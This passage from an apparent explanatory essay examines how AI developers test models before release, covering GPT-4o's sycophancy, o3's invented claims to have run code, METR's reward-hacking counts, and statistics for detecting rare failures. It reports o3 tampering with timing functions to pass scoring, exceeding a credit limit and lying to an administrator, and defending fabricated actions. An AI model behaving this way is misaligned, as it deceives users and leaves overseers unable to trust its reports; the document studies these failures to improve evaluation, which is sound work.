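OpenAI would also have had to test the model in the form people used, with the app's system prompt and perhaps with memory switched on. Klem and Peters gave the same prompts to four companies' models through their consumer apps and through the API, which programmers use. The models were generally more sycophantic in the apps. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 7.6 times as high in the app as through the API. But DeepSeek sided with both parties to the same moral conflict more often through the API (82.3% of cases) than in its app (43%).

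Even a good measure of sycophancy would have needed a limit that could stop the launch. Without one, OpenAI might only have tracked sycophancy, as it did deception. Comparing HH only with GG would also have hidden part of the problem, since GG was sycophantic too. Still, a bad score would have changed the argument inside the company, because the testers would have had a number to weigh against the A/B results and could have shown everyone what their vague feeling was about.

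### An opt-in alpha phase

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase before launch, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback. HH might well have failed such a trial quickly, because its most vocal users complained as soon as it was public, and OpenAI saw within a weekend that the launch had gone wrong.

The people in the A/B test had presumably received the same sort of answers, but the company mostly collected their ratings and usage, which it averaged. A volunteer can write that the chatbot called a terrible idea brilliant and attach the conversation, so even a minority of volunteers can raise the alarm. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-way choice, 45.4% of people preferred one of the less flattering chatbots, and a few dozen people like them could have produced plenty of complaints.

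Volunteers can miss problems too. People who sign up to test software probably know more about chatbots than most users and may recognise flattery sooner, but they may also be less likely to ask about their marriage or their medication. Testers who believe the praise have no reason to report it. An alpha phase would probably have caught HH's obvious, general flattery, but it would be less likely to catch a model that flatters mainly people in distress.

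It would also have left OpenAI with the same decision. The company would still have had to weigh the A/B results against the testers' doubts, with written complaints from volunteers adding to those doubts.

### Letting testers' doubts block a launch

A rule letting testers' doubts block a launch is the change that most directly addresses what happened. OpenAI already had the doubts, so applying the rule would have needed no new evidence, and the A/B results could not have overridden them.

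The objection is that "slightly off" is a weak reason to stop a product. Experienced testers can dislike a new tone because they are used to the old one, and a company that acted on every such feeling would delay many good updates. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good updates a strict rule would delay.

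A milder rule would have been enough here. If testers say that a model feels wrong, the company delays the launch while someone finds out why. The testers share the conversations that bothered them, a colleague writes a few dozen similar prompts, and they compare the new model's answers with those of several older models. This might take a few days. Extra time would have been valuable in April 2025 if OpenAI had used it to check a particular suspicion in this way, but the launch decision gave nobody a reason to ask for it.

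### What OpenAI changed and what later measurements found

As well as letting behaviour problems block a launch, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. The first results appeared with GPT-5 in August 2025. Besides the fixed evaluation, OpenAI measured how many answers were sycophantic in a random sample from early A/B tests. The share was lower than for the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This improved on the method used in April, when the A/B test recorded whether people liked the answers, because OpenAI was now also checking the answers themselves.

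OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that less obnoxious flattery is a large short-term gain but warns that this kind of training could eventually make sycophancy harder to notice.

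Later system cards are less informative about sycophancy. The baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include tests for emotional reliance and a pilot of OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations, but no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure it internally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions the closest thing to the promised alpha phase, which is feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. The partners were trying out real uses of a model designed for complex work, which is a different test from having volunteers chat about their lives.

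OpenAI writes system cards for models it releases, so they offer little evidence of whether testers can now block a launch. The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, after some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that it wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. One of the measures on which HH had done so well was whether users came back daily.

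Outside measurements support OpenAI's claim about open flattery. Klem and Peters cite Kirgis and colleagues, who held simulated 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT and scored the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy. The average fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. Less obvious forms have been more persistent. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments that 102 models from 17 companies gave for and against what a user was already inclined to do. The models included several that were current in September 2026, and every one gave more arguments in favour. There has been no significant trend since 2024.

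## o3's invented actions, found by outside testers before release

On 16 April 2025, eight days before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The same day Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI models, published evidence that o3 claimed to have done things it had not done. It would say it had run a program when it had no way to run one, and it would defend the claim when the user doubted it. A model's false claim to have run code, searched or taken some other action is called fabricated tool use.

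Before o3's release, Transluce tested a version of the model and found that it claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, but OpenAI still released the model.

### Transluce's search

For *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations with o3. People wrote some of the prompts, and automated investigators (language models instructed to question another model over several turns) produced the rest. The o3 they tested had no tool for running code, so any claim that it had run code was false.

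The group then searched the transcripts with Docent, its own software, which uses a language model to read each conversation and find passages that match a question in plain English. A keyword search would have missed many claims to have run a program, because they can be worded in so many ways. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT.

Seventy-one in roughly a thousand is about 7%, but that figure doesn't estimate how often o3 did this in ordinary use. Many of the prompts were meant to provoke this kind of claim, while ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe, give the model little occasion to make it. The count also covers only the laptop story, not other invented actions.

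### A conversation about a prime number

One of the published conversations starts with a user asking o3 for a large random prime number. o3 gives one and says it has tested the number. The request is clever because a language model can hardly test whether a very large number is prime without running code, while the user can check quickly with ordinary software.

The user asks how o3 got the number. o3 presents a Python program and says it ran it. When the user points out that the number isn't prime, o3 agrees but still claims to have run the program, saying it must have made a mistake when copying the number from its terminal. When the user asks for the real prime, o3 replies that the number is lost because it has closed the session.

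If the user had stopped after the first answer, this would have been an ordinary error. A fixed evaluation with one question and one correct answer would have marked it wrong, and the score would have made o3 look bad at primes. The user had to ask three follow-up questions to show that o3 was making up an account of how it got its answer.

### Why o3 might invent actions

Transluce proposed several explanations, some of which could apply to any language model. Models make false statements about many things, and their own actions may be among them. Human raters who can't check whether a model ran some code may reward it for saying it did. A model trained to go along with users may accept a question's assumption that there was a program. A model that had tools in training may act as if it still had them.

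Two further explanations are specific to reasoning models. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards these models mainly for correct final answers. A model that can't solve a problem gets no more reward for saying so than for making a confident guess, and the guess is sometimes right. The second is that o3 had no access to its chain of thought from previous turns. When a user asked how it had found a number, the reasoning that produced the number was gone, so o3 could only say that it didn't know or make up a plausible answer.

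Missing reasoning would explain the excuses in the prime conversation quite well, but not the first false claim, which o3 made in the same turn as its reasoning. An earlier case also suggests that missing reasoning isn't the whole explanation. The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which OpenAI's researchers asked o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, for a brownie recipe with online references. The model acknowledged in its chain of thought that it couldn't open web addresses, but it gave the user made-up links instead of saying so.

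Later evidence gives some support to the explanation based on rewards. When training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. GPT-5 deceived users much less than o3 did. OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### A thousand conversations and months of public use

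Transluce also found false claims about tool use in o1 and o3-mini. Both models were widely used by then, and OpenAI had offered o3-mini to free ChatGPT users. Transluce could still present the behaviour as a surprise, even though ordinary users had already had far more conversations with these models than it could have collected.

One reason is that a user often has no way of knowing that an action was invented. Someone who asks for a calculation and gets a reasonable figure "from Python" will probably believe that the figure is right and that the model ran Python. Someone who notices that the figure is wrong may never ask where it came from. And a user who gets as far as the laptop story has only one strange conversation, which looks like a fluke until somebody compares it with seventy others.

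Transluce found the invented actions by asking for things it could check, continuing to ask, and reading all the answers together. None of this needs a long testing period. OpenAI was in an even better position to do it, since it had real users' conversations with o1 and o3-mini, along with the hidden reasoning. Searching these records for claims of running code when no code had run might have revealed the behaviour months before o3 existed.

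A small search was enough here because the behaviour was fairly easy to provoke once somebody thought to try. If it had appeared only once in a million conversations, a search of a thousand would most likely have missed it.

### METR's count of reward hacking

METR was testing o3 in the same weeks, in a period that OpenAI put at 15 days, and found a related problem. It gave the model programming and research tasks with automatic scoring, and in roughly 1 to 2% of attempts o3 tried to cheat the scoring. (OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) gives the figure as roughly 1%.)

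In one task, o3 had to make a piece of code for a graphics processor run faster. It successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. One method was to replace the timing functions with ones that always recorded a tiny running time.

As with the prime number, o3 delivered work that looked finished and wasn't. But a fabricated action deceives the person reading the answer, whereas tampering with a timer gives a program a false reading. METR also had an advantage, because its scoring software kept a record of what o3 had done to it.

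According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and wrote that "we only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds". It expected that more effort could bring out higher performance. OpenAI shared only a subset of its own test results. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs to suggest deliberate underperformance, but warned that outputs might not show it.

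In June 2025, METR returned to the subject in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Its first count had come largely from checking runs with suspiciously high scores. When its staff read every run on some of the tasks, they found far more cheating. METR now counted cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, compared with fewer than 1% on a larger and more general set. It suggested that one reason for the difference was that o3 could see the scoring code on RE-Bench.

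Checking only implausibly high scores can miss many attempts to cheat. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 20 of 100 runs, succeeds in 8, and gets an implausibly good score in 5. Someone who investigates only those 5 runs would report a cheating rate of 5%, while someone who reads all 100 could find all 20 attempts. The failed attempts are equally good evidence of what the model is inclined to do.

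More time would have helped here, because testers facing a launch date read only the runs that look oddest. Software can do some of the reading, though. When METR tested GPT-5 that summer, it had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this detected many cases of cheating.

### What OpenAI disclosed on release day

OpenAI included a good deal of bad news in the system card, such as the following results from its tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

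| Test | Measure | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, questions about people | Correct | 59% | 36% | 47% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 33% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | Correct | 49% | 20% | 47% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 51% | 79% | 44% |

o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on PersonQA. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong, but said it needed more research to understand the cause.

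If both percentages are shares of all the questions, they allow a rough check of this explanation. o3 left about 8% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o1 about 37%, so o3 was much more willing to answer. But about 36% of o3's answers were wrong, compared with about 25% of o1's. The extra questions o3 answered were presumably harder, which could account for the difference. Either way, o3 was worse than o1 at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly, which fits Transluce's suggestion that training gave the model little reason to admit when it couldn't solve a problem.

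The card also summarises METR's findings and Apollo Research's tests for deception. In one of Apollo's scenarios, the model had 100 computing credits and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it falsely said it had stayed within the original amount. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. OpenAI called this relatively harmless but thought everyday users should know about such "discrepancies between the models' statements and actions".

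A careful reader could have learned from this that o3 sometimes misreports what it does, but the card does not mention Transluce or o3's false claims to have run code. None of OpenAI's published tests measured those claims. PersonQA and SimpleQA check statements about the world, and a model could score perfectly on both while giving a false account of how it found the answers. Apollo's scenarios gave the model a goal and pushed it strongly to pursue that goal, whereas Transluce's users had only asked for help with things like prime numbers.

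OpenAI put considerable effort into other testing. Red teamers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological information out of the models, and OpenAI used the 309 conversations they flagged to check a new safety monitor. A decent test of fabricated tool use would have taken a small part of that effort.

### When OpenAI learned of Transluce's result

Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and published its findings on release day, 16 April 2025. In a system card that August, OpenAI wrote that o3 would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken, and cited Transluce's study. Neither organisation has published an account of their contact before the release, so it is unclear whether Transluce told OpenAI about the behaviour before publishing, or how far in advance.

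The right remedy depends on when OpenAI learned of the finding. If it heard early, it could have warned users but didn't, and more testing would have changed nothing. If it heard at the last minute, a few more days between the end of testing and the launch could at least have given it time to add the finding to the system card. If Transluce told nobody until it published, OpenAI needed a rule requiring outside testers to report surprising behaviour as soon as they see it.

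Still, OpenAI had some warning. Its own researchers had caught o1-preview making up links before that model's release in September 2024, seven months before o3's. The obvious next step was to build a test for this failure and run it on every later model in the same line.

An early report probably would not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI did not yet treat deception as grounds for blocking one. Retraining would also have been slow. GPT-5, in which OpenAI says it reduced this behaviour, came out almost four months after o3. But OpenAI could have warned users in a single paragraph.

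### What users saw

User reports began on the first day. In a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), a user described asking for a technical detail about how the video game Final Fantasy VII works. The model searched modding forums and found some good information, but then hallucinated some details and used them in its further research. The final answer was wrong, and the user called the steps the model gave for reaching it "totally fabricated".

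A mathematician who tried o3 saw behaviour closer to what Transluce found. The model made up a number and wrote code that supposedly computed it but did little more than print it.

In the Final Fantasy report, o3 searched the web and still invented part of its work. This helps answer a possible objection to Transluce's study, which tested o3 without a code tool. In ChatGPT, o3 could run Python and search the web, so the problem might have disappeared once the model could do what it claimed. Tools probably make some false claims unnecessary without removing the tendency to make them.

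Both users could tell because they were experts in what they had asked about. Other people's complaints would have been hard to sort, because o3 also made many ordinary mistakes. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5's reasoning version. A person who caught an error therefore had little reason to suspect anything unusual behind it.

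### Rates of deception in o3 and later models

OpenAI first published measurements of this kind of deception in o3 when it released GPT-5, almost four months after o3 became public. OpenAI built tasks in which an honest response has to state that something is missing, and used a monitor to check the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

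| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle that makes them impossible | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tasks with a broken tool | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that isn't there | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The test with broken tools comes closest to what Transluce found. OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, then checked whether the model acknowledged that the tool wasn't working or made up an answer. o3 failed 61% of the time, so twenty attempts would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The test required someone to think of breaking the tool, but it didn't require a long evaluation period.

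GPT-5's improvement over o3 looks smaller in real use than in the tests. Its rate was between about a third and a tenth of o3's in the three constructed tests, but a little under half of o3's in representative conversations. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible coding tasks, broken tools and missing inputs, the same situations that the three tests cover. Some of what the model learned seems not to have carried over to other situations. GPT-5 did modestly better than o3 on a fourth test, which measured whether a model holds back from answering questions that have no proper answer. GPT-5 held back 53% of the time and o3 44%.

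The 4.8% figure covers all kinds of deception, including minor ones such as leaving out sources that the instructions required, so it isn't a rate of fabricated tool use. The monitor also makes mistakes. On conversations that OpenAI had already labelled, 81% of those it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If it did equally well on real conversations, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 (4.8 × 0.81 / 0.84) and 2.0% for GPT-5. If deception was rarer in real use than in the labelled set, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms and the true rates would be lower.

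Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* has very similar figures, with covert actions in 5.12% of tests for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5. The drop is good supporting evidence because a different organisation measured it with different tests. The matching levels are probably a coincidence, because rates in constructed scenarios depend heavily on how the scenarios are built. For example, GPT-5's deception rate in a test of whether it would falsify a log rose from 3.4% to 21% when Apollo told it more forcefully to care only about its goal.

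OpenAI has since tried to get models to report on themselves. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method in which a model answers and then separately reports whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so an admission doesn't lower the answer's score. If Transluce was right about the incentives, this removes the penalty that made o3 better off bluffing. The method still depends on the model having some record of what it did, which o3 lacked when users asked about an earlier turn.

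OpenAI has also expanded its deception tests as it has found new behaviours. For GPT-5.4, it repeated its deception checks on representative prompts and added checks for two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

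## How many trials it takes to see a rare behaviour

Transluce needed only about a thousand conversations to find o3's invented actions, because o3 was easy to provoke. Many failures are far rarer. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about medication in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, each made up of one message and one reply. A small team could talk to this model for months without seeing the failure, but a billion messages would produce about 10,000 instances. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models answer billions a day.

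### The detection formula and the rule of three

Let p be the probability that one trial shows the behaviour. The trial misses it with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

P(seeing it at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance of showing it at least once. More than nine times out of ten, the developer would finish the test without seeing it.

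If a behaviour has probability p of appearing in any one trial, the number of trials n that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For a behaviour that appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations, n is about 300,000 conversations.

Solving the same equation for p gives the rule of three: if n trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, n trials would show no failure at most 5% of the time.

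| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure | Upper limit on the rate after a clean test | Failures per billion messages at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

Even if a test of 10,000 conversations finds no failures, the model could still fail 300,000 times per billion messages. The developer would need about 630,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the medication failure at least three times, which would be enough to rule out a fluke.

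### Why calendar time drops out

The formula depends on the number of trials, not on how long testing lasts, so an extra month helps only as much as the trials run in it. If a conversation takes 20 seconds, one copy of the model needs 69 days to get through 300,000 of them, while a thousand copies running side by side need 100 minutes. Twenty people who each hold 50 conversations a day would need 300 working days.

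In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed how much the testing time for computers that control things like aircraft depends on how often they handle inputs. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, and assumed that each test input takes a tenth of a second. If the system handles ten inputs a second in use, the expected testing time before a failure appears is 1.14 million years. If it handles one input a day, the expected time is 1.32 years, because it has to handle far fewer inputs correctly in each mission.

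Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. This may well be true of chatbots. A person who spends a minute on each of 300,000 conversations needs 5,000 hours. An automatic grader is faster, but if it wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, it will mix about 300 false alarms with about 3 real failures. A person can read those 303 conversations in a day or two, so a mediocre grader followed by a human reader may be good enough.

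### When test prompts differ from real ones

All these calculations, like the basic version of Li and colleagues' stopping rule, assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is about medication and the model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 of those, which produces the overall rate of 1 in 100,000. A test of 300,000 coding questions would then never reveal the failure, while a test of 300 conversations about medication would have about a 95% chance of revealing it.

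Smaller mismatches also matter. If medication comes up a tenth as often in the test as in real use, the failure's rate in the test is 1 in a million, and 300,000 conversations have only a 26% chance of revealing it. The rule of three doesn't account for this mismatch, so a developer who saw no failures and believed the prompts were representative would still use it to announce an upper limit of 1 in 100,000.

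Conventional software testing has the same weakness. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a mathematical study of how software improves with testing, Brady, Anderson and Ball argue that a tester's results give virtually no information about how the software will perform for a customer whose inputs are quite different. In their experience as developers, a testing team soon finds little more, but a new tester then quickly finds several important faults. They also suggest that it is more efficient for different testers to work at the same time than one after another. This is a reason for an AI developer with a fixed launch date to add testers with different habits before adding weeks of testing.

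### What older software research found

In 1984 Ed Adams published a study of how often individual faults in IBM's systems made the software fail. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running time (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). About 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that people observed (Hatton, 2001, *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*). Few other data sets can support such estimates. IBM knew how long its software had run because it charged customers by machine usage (Derek Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*).

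A software fault that appears about once in 5,000 years of running time is too rare for a test team to wait for. But if 5,000 customers each run the program continuously, one of them will encounter it about once a year.

Common faults appear early and engineers fix them, so the remaining faults are ever rarer and testing becomes less productive. Littlewood and Strigini modelled the average time to the next failure in a command-and-control system. After the 40th failure, at 6,380 units of running time, the estimate was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the system had run for almost twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold. In Brady and colleagues' explanation, the chance that any one fault survives falls exponentially with testing, but the overall failure rate of a large system with faults of many different sizes falls only in inverse proportion to the number of tests.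 Doubling the number of tests then halves the failure rate.

When a system must almost never fail, even perfect test results are weak evidence that it is reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees the software run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, this observer should expect an even chance of another 10,000 without one, but only about a 1% chance of a further million. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the software must first run for a billion hours without failing. Other evidence, such as the record of very similar products, can raise confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that for complex software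 it rarely raises it enough to make up for such a large shortfall in testing.

An AI developer with enough computers can easily test for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but can't test for a rate of 1 in a billion before release. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take three billion trials without a failure, and every trial would have to be graded. Clean test results alone can't justify releasing a model to the whole world when even one instance of a failure would be unacceptably harmful.

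Littlewood and Strigini note that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time. The problem is probably worse with a language model, because retraining can change its answers to prompts unrelated to the repair. Trials on the old checkpoint are then weaker evidence about how the retrained model will behave.

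### Forecasting failures from a smaller test

If a model gives a bad answer 1 time in 100,000 on average, the risk may be the same for every query, since language models choose their words partly at random, or one query in 100,000 may get a bad answer every time. A tester who runs 10,000 different queries 100 times each will almost certainly see a bad answer among the million results in the first case. In the second, the chance is only 9.5%, because repeating the other queries doesn't help.

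Jones and colleagues, most of whom were at Anthropic, developed a forecasting method for cases between these extremes. They start by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour. Two queries may both get harmless answers when tried once, even if one has an elicitation probability of 0.001% and the other 5%. The model is much closer to failing on the second, but an ordinary pass-or-fail test would not show this difference.

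The next step is to concentrate on the riskiest queries. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises, and keeps the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives grounds for expecting these scores to follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ as + b

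Here s is a score, and a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten points. They forecast the riskiest query among n at deployment by extending the line to the score that only 1 query in n exceeds and converting that score back into a probability.

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. Of these, 1 in 100 scores above −2, an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and 1 in 1,000 scores above −1.5, a probability of 1.1%. The threshold therefore rises by 0.5 when the queries above it become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues for two more tenfold steps, 1 query in 100,000 will score above −0.5. The developer therefore forecasts that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 19% of the time, although none of the 1,000 test queries produced it much more than 1% of the time.

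The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level. It also gives the chance of at least one bad answer when each query has its own probability of getting one. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the detection formula without the assumption that every trial has the same probability. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is very likely to get a bad answer.

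They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and compared them with results from sets of up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes, forecasts of the riskiest query were off by a factor of about 50 on average. That is a large error, but a simpler method was off by a factor of about 250. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, whereas the new one fitted a line to the top ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

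Even if a forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, a developer can use it to judge whether to expect a handful of failures or a hundred thousand. It is less useful for a company whose release rule sets an exact limit on failures.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated the dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting such an answer.

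The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, of the kind that turn a general model into a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad option, and were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points for the researchers' method and 18 for the simpler one.

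Because the line is fitted to ten points, a few unusual queries in the test can change its slope. Even the largest deployments in the experiments were small enough to run in full, and the researchers extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending it by six. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. Testers also have to define the behaviour before they can measure it.

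### Estimating rare answers with an unsafe copy

If a query gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, estimating that rate by simple repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers for that one query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that takes less computation.

Testing a model with one answer per request can miss most of the requests it would sometimes answer harmfully. In one experiment, five small models that anyone can download each received 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

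An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and with this many answers, even a very accurate judge can noticeably inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged just 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would have at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo implies that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers. Unless it was much worse at judging Llama's answers, most of the 74% is probably real.

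The cheaper method is a form of importance sampling, a standard way of estimating rare events. It works as follows.

1. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by steering it, which means altering its internal activity as it writes. To get harmful answers, for example, they weaken the pattern of activity associated with refusing a request.
2. They keep the unsafe version close to the original by blending the two models' word choices, or by letting the original take over after the first few words. They choose the settings on a small share of the requests.
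3. They collect answers from the unsafe version, and the judge marks the harmful ones.
4. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version, and take the average.

In symbols, with k answers x₁ to xₖ:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 100,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. A thousand answers from the unsafe version then include about 100 harmful ones. If the original model was 10,000 times less likely to write each harmful answer, each gets a weight of 0.0001. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives the original model's correct rate of 1 in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10 million answers to collect 100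 harmful ones.

The savings are smaller in practice, because the weights vary and a few large ones can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, on 20 leading questions for each, and it saved the most samples where the bad answers were rarest.

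The brute-force estimates used 10,000 answers per request. For behaviours rarer than about 1 in 10,000, those samples contain one harmful answer or none, so they are a weak check. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, which no sampling experiment could confirm. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that steering doesn't encourage, the unsafe version may never produce that failure. The estimate will then be too low, with no sign of the error.

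Angell and colleagues also had another AI model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A precise estimate of one query's risk is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who ask the same thing in their own words. The researchers used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and, since they split the rewordings at random, both sets presumably contained versions of the same requests.

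The method requires the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so most outside evaluators could not use it. The experiments also covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. The researchers describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations but have not tested those versions.

### What deliberate search gains and gives up

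Red teaming improves the odds by raising p, the chance that a behaviour appears in any one conversation. If skilled testers find prompts that bring out the dangerous medication advice in 1 conversation in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, they need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Raising p a thousandfold helps as much as running a thousand times as many conversations, and a person with a good idea can sometimes raise it that much in an afternoon.

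Forecasts can help direct the search. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacking prompts and an expensive one that wrote fewer, better ones. They picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. Where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference to the result, they were right 79% of the time.

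But the red team can't say how often an ordinary user will meet the failure. A rate of 1 in 100 applies to the red team's prompts, and converting it to a rate for the public requires knowing how often the public writes prompts like those. Importance sampling also makes failures artificially common, but Angell and colleagues can correct for this because they can calculate how likely each answer was under both versions of the model. The red team can't make a similar correction because nobody can calculate how likely a member of the public is to type a particular prompt.

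Jones and colleagues point out that a search can mislead in either direction. It may find a failure too rare to ever occur in practice, or miss a common one because the searchers tried the wrong kind of prompt or stopped at a fairly good attack when a better one existed. If a search finds nothing, the rule of three can't be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate, because the prompts are not a random sample.

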